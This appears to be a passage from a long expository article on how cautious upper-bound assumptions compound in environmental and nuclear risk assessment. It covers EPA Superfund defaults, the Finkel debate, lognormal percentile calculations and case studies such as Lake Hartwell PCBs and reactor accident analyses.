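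Another explanation, Finkel believed, was that scientists had spent the previous decade putting far more effort into hypotheses that would lower risk estimates than into ones that would raise them. They looked for doses below which a chemical does no harm, or for reasons why people might be less sensitive than rodents. Fewer asked whether chemicals reinforce each other, or whether some that are harmless to rodents cause cancer in people. EPA could make use of this imbalance by starting from a cautious default and lowering it as research came in. If it started from a middle estimate, the lopsided research might push that estimate below the true risk. Finkel gave no figures for the research effort on either side, so this remains an informed impression.

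McClellan and North had a strong counterexample in formaldehyde. EPA's default method put the upper-bound cancer risk from breathing air with 1 part per million at 0.016. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde reached nasal tissue, using the bonds it forms between DNA and protein. The upper bound fell to 0.0028 with measurements from rats, and to 0.00033 with measurements from monkeys, whose breathing is closer to ours. Whatever the researchers' motives were, this reduction of about 48-fold came from better evidence about the body.

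Methylene chloride supports Finkel's argument better. EPA cut its risk estimate roughly ninefold after research on how animals and people break the chemical down, but it did not consider how uncertain the new model's many inputs were. Two government scientists, Portier and Kaplan, analyzed that uncertainty, and according to Finkel, their results implied that an estimate at the 95th percentile should have risen by a factor of 1.5. If so, the reduction came partly from replacing cautious inputs with central ones, which made the estimate less cautious while making it look more scientific.

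### How plausible conservatism would work

Finkel proposed a four-step procedure under which EPA would consider the competing models scientists have put forward to fill a basic gap in knowledge, identify those that knowledgeable scientists find plausible, and adopt as its default the one that tends to give higher risks. The straight-line dose model qualifies because it has substantial support in theory and data, no rival has so much more support that the straight line becomes implausible, and it gives higher risks than the other plausible models. The policy stops short of the worst imaginable case because it excludes an even more cautious curve, on which risk falls more slowly than dose. Scientists consider that curve plausible for some chemicals but not as a general rule.

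EPA would then work out distributions for the inputs to the chosen models, so that a manager could openly choose how cautious to be about them. Choosing a percentile of the final risk, rather than one for each input, removes the compounding that comes from multiplying high inputs.

The third step is to check the estimates. A study that finds no extra cancers in exposed people still puts an upper limit on how potent the chemical can be in humans, and assessors can compare an animal-based estimate with that limit. They can also check predicted emissions and concentrations against physical limits and measurements. EPA would also tell its audience plainly that its estimates are meant to be cautious.

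Finally, EPA would replace a default only if there were "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists", that the alternative was now at the cautious end of the plausible range. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, since one dissenter could block a change, and a bare majority might reverse itself the following year. Finkel thought one well-known departure from a default would probably have met his standard. Several chemicals, including some in petrol, cause kidney tumours in male rats, and EPA concluded that the tumours depend on a protein that people do not have in detectable amounts. Some researchers later proposed a different mechanism that might operate in humans, which Finkel took as a reminder that a scientific consensus can be wrong.

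These safeguards leave a gap, because EPA would choose the cautious model wherever scientists disagree, and no percentile applies to the combination. Suppose an assessment involves five such choices, all independent, and the cautious model has a 1 in 4 chance of being right each time. The chance that all five are right is about 1 in 1,000. Finkel argued that a chain of plausible assumptions must itself be plausible, "if perhaps unlikely", but the critics were asking how unlikely. He opposed averaging the models because the result can be meaningless. If one theory gives a risk of zero and another gives a high risk, the average is wrong under both. McClellan and North agreed that nobody should report the average alone, and wanted the manager to see both risks with the probability of each.

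McClellan and North objected most to the final step. Outside the range of observed data, scientists can rarely show that a default is implausible, so a better model that gives lower risks might never replace it. Finkel acknowledged that his standard is lopsided, because a more cautious model needs only a consensus that it is plausible, whereas a less cautious one can be adopted only once the default is no longer plausible. But he pointed out that McClellan and North accepted plausible conservatism for choosing defaults, and asked why it should become objectionable later. One answer is that caution is a substitute for data, so the case for it weakens as data become available. McClellan (2003), in *Risk assessment*, was still arguing for research to replace defaults with evidence about specific chemicals.

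### What Finkel conceded, and why the committee made no recommendation

Finkel agreed with critics that uneven caution distorts comparisons between risks, and in 1989 he had called this the fundamental flaw of conservatism. His remedy was to keep the level of caution roughly equal across assessments and to use central estimates for ranking. He added that no single ranking is correct, because two risks can change places depending on whether one compares their means or their upper bounds. The remedy is hard to apply to his own proposal, which sets no numerical level of caution for choosing models.

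He conceded that cautious defaults could stifle research if scientists came to believe that EPA had no interest in evidence of lower risk. He also admitted that requiring a consensus would slow the adoption of less cautious models in their early stages. He did not think this should deter anyone from doing thorough work, but McClellan and North thought it would.

He also criticized EPA's descriptions of its own figures. The agency tended to imply that its estimates were "95th percentile upper bounds" when they combined several such inputs with others that were not cautious. Though he was the critics' leading opponent, he made a cautious version of their main charge when he wrote that the result might still be more conservative than the 95th percentile. He found that EPA also erred in the other direction by routinely saying that the true risk could be as low as zero, even for chemicals where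 little evidence supported a harmless dose or where the estimate came from human cancers.

The committee's main report records a long discussion of whether EPA should follow plausible conservatism or aim for the estimate most likely to be true, but no consensus. Many members thought the choice was a matter of social values and belonged to elected officials and their appointees. They thought a recommendation from scientists would make it look like a scientific finding. Others replied that risk assessors understood the scientific side of the choice better than anyone, and that declining to recommend a principle was also a policy choice. The committee did agree that EPA had acted reasonably in adopting defaults, and that EPA should state the principle behind them, which it had never done.

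## How much caution the multiplication adds

Finkel and his opponents agreed that multiplying several 95th percentiles gives a result above the 95th percentile. The gap can be calculated exactly if the inputs are lognormal and independent, meaning that a high value of one doesn't change the chance of a high value of another. Two short papers in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis* contain the calculations. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, related the percentile of the inputs to the percentile of their product. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared that measure with a ratio that shows how much larger the estimate becomes.

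Lognormal inputs make the problem easy because the product of independent lognormal inputs is also lognormal. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) explains that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of independent normal variables is normal. The lognormal assumption is also realistic for some inputs. In EPA's experience, most large sets of soil samples from contaminated sites are closer to lognormal than to normal.

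### From the inputs' percentile to the product's

Each percentile has a normal score, z, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above the middle of a bell curve. For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645, so the logarithm of an input at that percentile is 1.645 × σ above the logarithm of its median, where σ is the input's log standard deviation.

Multiplying the inputs adds these distances, so the logarithm of the point estimate is z times the sum of the sigmas above the middle of the product's bell curve. But the width of that curve is not the sum of the sigmas. For independent quantities the squares of the standard deviations add up, so the width is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is smaller. Dividing the distance by the width gives the product's own normal score:

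product's score = z × (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

product's percentile = Φ(product's score)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given score. The compounding comes entirely from the difference between the sum and the square root. High values of independent inputs rarely occur together, but the point estimate is calculated as if they always did.

If n inputs have the same sigma, the fraction simplifies to √n. Two inputs at the 95th percentile then have a product with a score of 1.645 × 1.414, or 2.326, which is the 99.0th percentile. (Figures below without a named source are original calculations from this formula.)

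When two independent inputs are each set at their 95th percentile, their product has about a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the estimate. A common shortcut multiplies the two 5% chances and gets 1 in 400, which would put the estimate at the 99.75th percentile. The shortcut leaves out cases where the product exceeds the estimate because one input is extremely high and the other only moderately high. With five inputs, the formula gives about 1 in 8,500, while the shortcut gives 1 in 3.2 million.

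The table shows how the effect grows. Its last two columns depend on sigma, set here at 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which means each input falls within a factor of two of its median about two-thirds of the time. This value of sigma is between those for water intake (0.49) and years at one address (0.95).

| Inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Estimate ÷ true 95th percentile | Estimate ÷ mean |
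|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 4.2 | 15 |
| 4 | 99.95 | 9.8 | 37 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 23 | 90 |

For independent lognormal inputs, the percentile rises fastest when the sigmas are equal. The critics' claim that multiplying two 95th percentiles gives a result above the 99th, and multiplying three gives one above the 99.9th, is therefore slightly too strong for such inputs. It does hold for some other distributions. If each input is uniformly distributed between zero and a maximum, two 95th percentiles give the 99.5th and three give the 99.95th.

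Bogen noted that the effect also depends on which percentile the assessor picks. Medians don't compound, because z is zero, but three inputs at the 90th percentile give the 98.7th percentile of the product. Low values compound downwards in the same way, so an assessor who multiplies all the optimistic values and then all the pessimistic ones gets far too wide a range. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* gives an example with three inputs, each with a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th. Multiplying the extremes puts the product's 95th percentile at a million times its 5th, when the true ratio is about 2,900.

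An assessor can also use the formula to work back from a target percentile for the product to a percentile for each input. To reach the 95th percentile of a product of five equally spread inputs, the assessor should set each one at about its 77th percentile.

### The size of the exaggeration

Cullen's ratio, F, is the point estimate divided by the value that really lies at the chosen percentile of the product. For lognormal inputs:

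F = exp[z × (sum of the sigmas − square root of the sum of their squares)]

For the five inputs in the table, the sum is 3.47 and the square root is 1.55. Multiplying the difference, 1.92, by 1.645 gives 3.15, and the exponential of that is about 23. An assessor who treats the product of these five inputs as a 95th percentile therefore overstates that percentile by a factor of about 23.

The ratio to the mean is larger. Each input's 95th percentile is 2.46 times its mean, so the ratio for five inputs is 2.46 to the fifth power, or about 90. Nichols and Zeckhauser's 32-fold example corresponds to a slightly narrower spread, a sigma of about 0.5.

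The same estimate is about 300 times the median and 3,300 times the most likely value, which was the budget office's basis for comparison.

A high percentile alone does not show that an estimate is much too large. If the five inputs each had a sigma of 0.05, their product would still be at the 99.99th percentile, because the percentile depends on the sigmas' relative sizes, not their absolute sizes. But F would be 1.26, and the estimate would be only 1.5 times the mean. This is Finkel's distinction between the level of conservatism, which is the percentile, and the amount, which is how far the estimate is above the truth.

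Cullen applied the measures to five published simulations as well as to simple products. She found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less in others. Differences in spread and dependence among the inputs can produce this kind of variation.

### Inputs with unequal spreads

If one input varies much more than the rest, it largely determines the spread of the product, and setting the others high barely changes the percentile. EPA relied on this in its 2004 reply to the critics. It accepted that their reasoning would be correct if all the inputs had the same variability and shape, but said this was rarely the case.

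Moderate differences in spread between inputs reduce the compounding only slightly. Years at one address has about twice the sigma of water intake, yet setting both at the 95th percentile would put their product at the 98.7th, barely lower than with equal spreads. EPA's defaults are lower, at about the 88th percentile for water and the 93rd for years. With each input's own score in the formula, they combine to about the 97th percentile. Dawoud and Purucker's simulation, which included all the inputs to the exposure factor, put the default slightly above the 97.5th. The defaults in this equation do compound, but much less than in the five-input example.

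The spreads differ much more in EPA's illustration. The concentration of a chemical varies by three orders of magnitude, while most other inputs, such as the volume of air people breathe, vary by about 25% either way. EPA gave no distributions, so this calculation assumes three of these other inputs and treats both ranges as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The sigmas are then about 2.1 for concentration and 0.14 for each of the others. Setting all four inputs at their 95th percentiles puts the product at about its 97th percentile, compared with the 99.95th for four equal spreads.

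EPA also said that using the mean concentration and the 95th percentile of every other input would give a result much closer to the mean exposure than to the 95th percentile of exposure. With these sigmas, the result is 1.9 times the mean, and the true 95th percentile is 3.5 times the mean. The result is closer to the mean, but it is at the 91st percentile of exposure.

EPA then compared this illustration to its Superfund calculations, which it fits less well. Soil samples from one site may differ a thousandfold, but the calculation uses the site average, which has little uncertainty when there are many samples. In that case concentration does not dominate, and the compounding depends on the other inputs. The illustration better fits a population in which every household has its own well and concentrations differ greatly between wells.

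EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992), which the agency replaced in 2019, gave the critics a more useful answer. When assessors had no exposure data or simulation, the guidelines suggested setting one or more of the most influential inputs at or near the maximum and leaving the rest at their means. The aim was an estimate between the 90th percentile and the highest exposure in the population. For the five inputs in the table, setting one at the 95th percentile and the rest at their means puts the estimate at the 91st percentile, and setting two at the 95th puts it at the 97th. An assessor can therefore reach the intended range without using upper bounds for all five inputs.

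### Inputs that rise together

Compounding also weakens if high input values tend to occur together. If the logarithms of the five inputs in the table have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the product of their 95th percentiles falls from the 99.99th percentile to the 98th. F drops from 23 to 3.6, and the estimate drops from 90 times the mean to 8 times.

If the inputs are perfectly dependent, they all reach their 95th percentiles together, so the product of those values is exactly the 95th percentile of the risk, and conservatism does not compound. The mean also rises, because extreme values coincide. In this example, the estimate is only about three-quarters of the mean, although it uses the same five upper bounds.

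Compounding is usually stronger when high values of one input tend to occur with low values of another. Pairing the highest water intake with the lowest body weight, which EPA refused to do in 1989, has this problem. If two equally spread inputs have a correlation of −0.3, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 99.7th percentile of the product, compared with the 99.0th without the correlation.

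Independent factors compound more strongly than factors with the positive correlations above. EPA therefore had the effect of independence backwards in 2004 when it concluded that combining default assumptions is reasonable, "especially for independent factors".

Analysts often don't know how their inputs depend on each other. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) gave an example with two lognormal inputs that had medians of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 10% and 20% of their means, respectively. If the inputs are independent, their product exceeds 14 about 6.5% of the time. If nothing is known about their dependence, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

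Ferson added that trying every possible correlation would not reveal this whole range, because correlation measures only one kind of dependence, so two inputs with zero correlation may still depend on each other. Many analysts nonetheless assume that all inputs are independent, often without saying so.

Without information about how two positive inputs vary together, multiplying their 95th percentiles guarantees only an estimate at or above the 90th percentile of their product. The product can exceed that estimate only if at least one input exceeds its own 95th percentile, and the chance of that is at most 5% plus 5%. The estimate would be as low as the 90th percentile only in a contrived case, where each input is in its top 5% exactly when the other is just below its own top 5%. Still, both the critics' 99th percentile and the assessor's claim to have reached at least the 95th depend on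 assumptions about how the inputs vary together.

### Whether the mean can exceed the 95th percentile

Finkel replied in 1989 that people who describe the multiplication as a cascade confuse probability with size. An unlikely value can still matter if it is large enough.

The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gives the example of an assessor who reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The errors do not cancel, because if the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the reported figure.

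In his appendix to that report, Finkel used this point to argue that if the 95th percentile of each input is below the input's mean, every extra step makes the final estimate *less* conservative compared with the mean. He thought this seriously undermined the charge of "cascading conservatism". The algebra is correct for independent inputs, because the ratio of the final estimate to the mean is then the product of the inputs' ratios, and multiplying by another ratio below 1 makes that product smaller.

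However, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile only when an input is very uncertain. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times its median, and the 95th percentile is exp(1.645σ) times its median, so the mean is higher only if σ exceeds 3.29. At that threshold, the input is typically uncertain by a factor of about 27 in either direction, and its 95th percentile is about 50,000 times its 5th. Finkel's own illustration used a factor of 25, at which he said the mean and the 95th percentile were virtually identical. The National Research Council's figures are consistent with this. The mean is at the 93rd percentile when σ is 3 and at the 98th when σ is 4. When σ is 1, which is still higher than the σ for years spent at one address, the mean is only at the 69th percentile.

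The same formulas show that a lognormal input's 95th percentile is at most about 3.9 times its mean, a limit reached when sigma is 1.645. This supports Finkel's case for a single input, but the limit grows when inputs are multiplied. Using the 95th percentile for each of five independent inputs could overstate the mean of their product by a factor of up to about 870, and for ten inputs by up to about 750,000. If the budget office had compared the estimate with the expected value, its "one million or more" would have required at least eleven such inputs, nearly all with a sigma close to 1.645.

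Finkel's real example was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, a measure of radioactivity, but only about 20% of homes were above that. If the levels were lognormal, the median was about 2.4, so using it as the typical value would have understated the average fourfold.

Finkel's example does not show that the 95th percentile is a modest choice. A lognormal distribution whose mean lies at the 80th percentile has a sigma of about 1.68, which puts the 95th percentile at about 39 picocuries per litre, or 3.9 times the mean. This is almost exactly the spread at which the 95th percentile exaggerates the mean the most.

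His argument may hold for potency. He cited an analysis in which a chemical's potency was uncertain by five orders of magnitude. If that range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution, sigma is 3.5 and the mean is 1.4 times the 95th percentile. Using the 95th percentile as the upper bound on potency would then offset some of the caution in the exposure inputs. But if the range covers 99% of the distribution, sigma is 2.2 and the 95th percentile is more than three times the mean.

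When a lognormal distribution's mean equals its 95th percentile, the highest 5% of values contribute 95% of that mean. The mean therefore depends mostly on the far tail, where data are scarcest. A limit on how potent a chemical can be would cut off part of that tail and could bring the mean well below the 95th percentile.

EPA made a similar argument using an example of 100 soil samples whose mean is far above their 95th percentile. But the example has little relevance to Superfund, because assessors there use the upper confidence limit on the mean, which cannot be below the measured mean.

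For distributions with very long tails, the National Research Council suggested summarizing the final risk by the average of its highest 5% of values. This average is always above both the 95th percentile and the overall mean. With a sigma of 1, it is 8.6 times the median, compared with 5.2 for the 95th percentile. It cannot exceed 20 times the mean, because the highest 5% of values cannot add up to more than the total of all values. Using such an average for every input, rather than for the final risk, would make compounding worse.

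### Adding upper bounds

Assessors also add upper bounds, for example when they sum the risks from several carcinogens at one site. The sum also becomes less likely to be too low as the number of chemicals grows, but its ratio to the mean does not compound. With the spread used in the table, the sum of any number of 95th percentiles is 2.5 times the sum of the means, whereas the product of five is 90 times the mean.

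EPA cited a 1997 analysis by Cogliano that found a similar pattern. As the number of carcinogens increased, the sum of their upper bounds became increasingly improbable as an estimate of overall risk. But central estimates differed from the sum by only a factor of 2 to 5, and Cogliano concluded that the sum was not misleading. This is a good defence of adding risks across chemicals, but not of multiplying upper-bound inputs within each chemical's estimate.

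EPA concluded that combining its default assumptions "does not result in exaggerated estimates", but said in the next sentence that without a detailed uncertainty analysis it is impossible to tell where in the plausible range the estimates lie. If so, neither EPA nor its critics had a basis for saying in general whether the estimates were exaggerated, because that can't be calculated from the formula without knowing the spreads of the inputs and the dependence between them.

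## What happened when fuller models replaced stacked assumptions

During the 1990s, several analysts modeled the variation in exposure at waste sites that EPA's defaults left out, then compared the simulated exposures with those defaults. Some defaults were close to the level EPA was aiming for, while a few were higher than any simulated exposure. The ratio was 27 in one comparison, but it compared the defaults with means rather than with a high percentile.

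### Sixteen routes of exposure

EPA wanted the cancer risk left after a clean-up to be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and aimed to keep 90 to 95% of exposed people at or below the chosen goal. In 1993, Burmaster and Harris argued in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that EPA's guidance is more protective than this aim requires. If they are right, the default estimates should be well above the 95th percentile of risk in a simulated population.

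Dawoud and Purucker checked this for 16 routes by which a substance in soil or groundwater can reach a resident. For each route, they simulated the exposure factor and divided EPA's default by the simulated 95th percentile, the ratio Cullen had proposed. A ratio of 1 means the default equals the top of EPA's target range, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice that.

| Source and type of harm | Swallowed | Breathed in | On the skin |
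|---|---|---|---|
| Water, cancer | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Water, other harms | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Water, radioactive substances | 1.5 | – | – |
| Soil, cancer | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Soil, other harms | 7.2 (adults), 1.6 (children) | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Soil, radioactive substances | 6.0 | – | – |

The remaining route, radiation from the ground, had a ratio of 1.3. Thirteen of the 16 ratios therefore lie between 0.7 and 1.8, far below the factor of 23 in the example with five equally spread inputs.

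The main reason is that one input usually accounts for most of the variation in risk, which limits the compounding. The number of years spent at one address accounts for 77% of the variation in cancer risk from drinking the water, 84% from breathing its vapour and 92% from skin contact in the shower.

For harms other than cancer, the number of years cancels out, and the amount of water drunk accounts for 83% of the variation. EPA's default of 2 litres a day is at about the 88th percentile, and the whole estimate is at about the 93rd, inside the target range. Dawoud and Purucker's own figures contradict their statement that every default for groundwater falls in the top 5% of simulated values.

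Soil on the skin gives a similar result. The amount that sticks to each square centimetre accounts for 96% of the variation in harms other than cancer. EPA described its default of 1 milligram as an upper bound, but it is only at about the 87th percentile of the distribution that Dawoud and Purucker used. They put the resulting estimate at about the 92.5th percentile.

When Dawoud and Purucker presented their result for the drinking-water default for cancer, they called EPA's values "reasonable approximations of the upper percentiles", but in their conclusions they called the same values "highly conservative". The default is about 1.1 times the simulated 97.5th percentile, so it slightly overshoots a target of the 90th to 95th percentile.

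They also treated the inputs as independent and expected that allowing for correlations would narrow the range of results. That expectation is right for body weight and water intake, because heavier people tend to drink more and the equation divides by weight. It would be wrong for two inputs that both raise exposure, such as years at one address and days a year at home, if people who rarely travel also rarely move.

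### Defaults above the assumed maximum

The three largest ratios all involve swallowing soil. EPA assumed that an adult swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day, all of it from the contaminated site. Dawoud and Purucker assumed that no adult swallows more than 50 milligrams a day, and that no more than half of it comes from the site. Each EPA value is twice the corresponding maximum, so together they give four times the largest intake their simulation allowed. For harms other than cancer, the default estimate was about four times the highest value the simulation produced.

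This is what Finkel called misestimation, because nobody in this simulated population swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day. The two excesses multiply, but an assessor who accepted these distributions should correct those two defaults rather than choose a lower percentile for every other input.

It is less certain whether EPA made the mistake, because the result depends on the maximum intake assumed. Dawoud and Purucker started from a 1987 paper by Peter LaGoy that suggested an average of 25 milligrams a day for adults. Other studies indicated that 50 milligrams was likely an overestimate, and Dawoud and Purucker used that figure as an absolute maximum. Some people who garden or dig for a living may well swallow more.

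For children, they had two published distributions. One ranged from 5 to 50 milligrams a day. The other, based on LaGoy's paper, had a most likely value of 100 and a maximum of 500. They chose the second, and EPA's default for harms other than cancer came out at 1.6 times the simulated 95th percentile. If they had chosen the first, EPA's 200 milligrams would have been four times the maximum, and the default would have exceeded anything the simulation could produce, even for the lightest child.

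The choice of household matters almost as much. Dawoud and Purucker chose homeowners, but repeating their drinking-water calculation for cancer with other groups' residence times gives very different ratios:

| Households used for years at one address | Default ÷ 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Farms | 1.1 |
| Homeowners | 1.6 |
| All households | 3.5 |
| Renters | 7.0 |

An analyst could defend EPA by citing the ratio for farms or attack it by citing the ratio for renters, without misreporting the data in either case. The ratios differ because the groups differ, and choosing among them means deciding whom the estimate should protect.

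Dawoud and Purucker worked for Lockheed Martin, which managed contaminated sites for the Department of Energy, so their client stood to save money if EPA relaxed its defaults. Only some of their choices favoured that client. Using homeowners instead of all households more than halved the apparent exaggeration, and so did their distribution for children's soil intake, but the low ceiling for adults increased it.

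The simulations also left out concentration and potency, two of the three terms in the risk equation. If both are upper bounds, the full risk estimate may overstate risk by more than these ratios suggest. Dawoud and Purucker excluded them because they vary by site and chemical, while exposure factors are much the same everywhere.

Dawoud and Purucker proposed that EPA replace its exposure defaults with one number for each route, taken from the 90th to 95th percentile of the simulated exposure factor. For cancer risk from drinking water, the 95th percentile is 0.0074 litres per kilogram per day, compared with 0.0117 from EPA's defaults. An assessor would still do one multiplication and report one figure, but the exposure inputs would no longer compound. The method would need different distributions where local habits are unusual. Their example was how much fish some Native Americans eat.

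### Fish from Lake Hartwell

In *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond* (1999), Ted Simon tested the defaults at a site with good local data. He worked for EPA but did the study in a private capacity. From 1955 to 1977, a factory near Pickens, South Carolina, discharged untreated wastewater containing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The PCBs washed downstream into Lake Hartwell and built up in the fish. Simon had 64 fish samples from the contaminated arm of the lake and survey results from 52 anglers.

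He first made a standard estimate, which assumed that an angler eats 46 meals of fish a year for 30 years, that each meal weighs 357 grams, and that the fish contains 7 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram. The meal size and number of meals were averages from the survey, and the concentration was the upper confidence limit on the average. Only the 30 years was a high value for an individual. The resulting cancer risk was 3.9 in 1,000, compared with 2.7 in 1,000 at the 95th percentile of the simulation. EPA's recommended mix of high and average inputs therefore exceeded the 95th percentile by a factor of about 1.4.

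The estimate meant to represent a typical angler was less accurate. Simon changed only the length of exposure, from 30 years to 9, and got a risk of 1.2 in 1,000. The simulated median was 0.22 in 1,000, less than a fifth of that. Most of the anglers ate fish about twice a month, but six of the 52 ate it about 15 times a month, which raised the average. Replacing upper bounds with means, as critics propose, can therefore still produce an estimate far above the risk most people face.

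A different kind of model changed the result far more. Simon followed 1,000 simulated people through life in stages, as they aged, gained or lost weight, and eventually moved away or died. The model also let the contamination change over time. Earlier modelling for the site had predicted that PCB levels in the fish would rise for about three years and become negligible within 20, as clean sediment buried the polluted mud. High-end risk fell to about 2 in 10,000, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 7.2 in 10,000. The standard estimate was almost 20 times higher than the central figure.

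The estimated risk fell because this simulation included the decline in contamination. People stayed longer than in the earlier simulation, with a median of 8.7 years instead of 4.4, which alone would have raised the risk. The standard estimate had assumed that the fish would be as contaminated in year 30 as in year 1. That is a cautious simplification, but it isn't an upper bound on a varying quantity, and the ordinary simulation did not correct it because it made the same assumption. The lower estimate is only as reliable as the prediction that sediment will bury the PCBs and keep them buried.

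Even a 20-fold reduction in the risk estimate, to 2 in 10,000, might not have changed the decision. According to GAO's *Improving Superfund Risk Assessments* (1994), EPA considered a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 serious enough to require action.

Some of the local data were not reassuring either. The median angler in Simon's distribution ate 23.7 grams of fish a day, almost as much as the 25 grams that EPA's handbook recommended for a high-end estimate. Simon thought the survey figures were probably too high. The interviewers had spoken mostly to men aged 20 to 65, and one person claimed to eat 1,200 grams of fish at a sitting.

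### Why 141 sites gave a ratio of 27

Viscusi et al. (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, found the largest gap between cautious and mean estimates in real assessments. They replaced EPA's cautious values for chemical concentration, years of exposure and the amount people swallow with means. Across 141 Superfund sites, the cautious inputs gave risks 27 times those based on means. With mean inputs, clean-up would have become optional at more than 40% of the sites that required it.

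Dawoud and Purucker's ratio of 1.6 for drinking water seems hard to reconcile with a ratio of 27 because it compares the default with the 95th percentile. Compared with means, the same default is about five times as high. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, give mean values of 1.4 litres of water a day, against EPA's 2, and 9 years of exposure, against EPA's 30. Using both means would reduce the estimate by a factor of 4.8, so the two groups nearly agree about exposure.

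If that case is typical of the 141 sites, a further factor of 5 to 6 must come mostly from concentration, which would make it the largest of the three factors. EPA's upper confidence limit rises when there are few samples, so part of the factor of 27 may reflect limited sampling. Taking more samples would reduce that part without any change in EPA's policy. A few badly sampled sites could also have raised the figure for the whole group.

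Some assessors used more conservative assumptions than EPA's guidance called for. After Hembra testified, GAO examined 20 of the roughly 70 assessments from 1992, two from each EPA region. Three overstated the contamination, two of them by using the highest sample instead of an estimate of the average. At a solvent-recycling plant in Massachusetts, this amounted to assuming that people spent all their time at the most polluted spot. The assessors there followed instructions from EPA's Boston office that conflicted with the national guidance.

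More of the assessments understated the risk than overstated it. Seven of the 20 understated the total because the assessors did not properly add up the sources of contamination. At a former textile works in Connecticut, the estimated cancer risk was 5 in 10,000 from groundwater and 4 in 10,000 from soil, but nobody reported that a resident exposed to both would face a risk of 9 in 10,000. GAO also found that 19 of the 20 assessments did not adequately explain the uncertainty in their data and assumptions, which supports Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint about hidden caution.

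The more than 40% of sites that shifted might still have been cleaned up. Below a risk of 1 in 10,000, EPA's regional officials could still order a clean-up if they explained why it was needed, and other environmental laws could require one regardless of the risk estimate. The choice between cautious and mean inputs mattered for a large minority of decisions, which is stronger evidence than the critics had in 1990, but somewhat under 60% of the sites that required clean-up would still have required it with mean inputs.

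Viscusi and Hamilton's own case against the programme depends little on whether EPA's inputs are too cautious. They kept EPA's exposure values for 150 sites but counted only people who would be exposed under current land use. They expected 731 cancers over 30 years, 652 of them at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. Clean-up at the median site would prevent 0.017 cancers, and the median cost per cancer prevented was $384 million. These clean-ups look expensive even if all of EPA's inputs are right, because so few people live near the sites.

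EPA's risk figures were much higher because it estimated the risk to one potentially exposed person and often assumed that somebody would build houses on the site. The housing assumption is a choice of scenario, so it has no percentile, and at an empty site it can determine the whole result. Simulating how much water future residents drink would not show whether anyone will live there.

Katherine Probst, who reviewed the two economists' later book in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate*, objected to how they counted benefits. Counting cases gives little weight to a serious risk to a handful of people. The economists also measured mainly cancer, although the chief concern at mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, is often nervous system damage from lead. As for hypothetical residents, she pointed out that Superfund can be traced to Love Canal in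 New York State, where people had built houses on a former industrial site.

In 1995, EPA began to base clean-ups on the likely future use of the land. According to Probst, this made them cheaper and left more contamination in place. Safety at those sites now depends on deed restrictions and similar controls, and in 2000 nobody had settled who should enforce them. EPA had replaced a cautious assumption with a less cautious one, that the controls would last.

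### Reactor accidents

For nuclear reactors, the biggest change came from calculating what analysts had previously assumed. In a 1982 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Sandia National Laboratories estimated the consequences of severe accidents. In its worst case, about two-thirds of the core's caesium escaped, starting an hour and a half after the accident began. At sites such as Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, this implied dozens of early deaths from radiation.

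The Commission's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, published in 2012, simulated accidents at those two plants step by step. Even in simulations where operators failed to prevent a meltdown, the core melted more slowly than the 1982 study had assumed, the containment building usually held for many hours, and much of the radioactive material settled inside the plant. At most a few per cent of the caesium escaped. Residents had more time to leave, and the predicted number of early deaths fell to essentially zero.

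Most of this reduction came from better physics, but the two studies also differed in which accidents they considered. The older one assumed a very large release and calculated its consequences. The newer one selected accidents by likelihood and screened out the rarest, so it does not prove that a release on the 1982 scale is impossible. The comparison is also not a clean test of compounding, because much of the original caution came from one assumed release rather than a series of upper bounds.

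### Caution in British nuclear safety cases

Compounding is easier to see in the accident calculations behind a safety case, the written argument that a nuclear plant is safe to operate. British operators describe their experience in the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015). To estimate the dose from an airborne release, an analyst multiplies the amount of radioactive material by the fraction released, the fraction that gets through the filters, and other factors. If three of these are each set at ten times their best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate, and the guide warns that this can happen "without the knowledge of the analyst".

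One operator routinely calculated both a worst-case dose and a best estimate. For radioactive material taken into the body, the worst case was about 200 times the best estimate. When the operator's staff reviewed the best estimate, they found that it already contained many cautious assumptions and was suitably cautious without the extra factor of 200.

At another plant, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel moving up a ramp, and the operator fitted an interlock to keep the door shut whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock.

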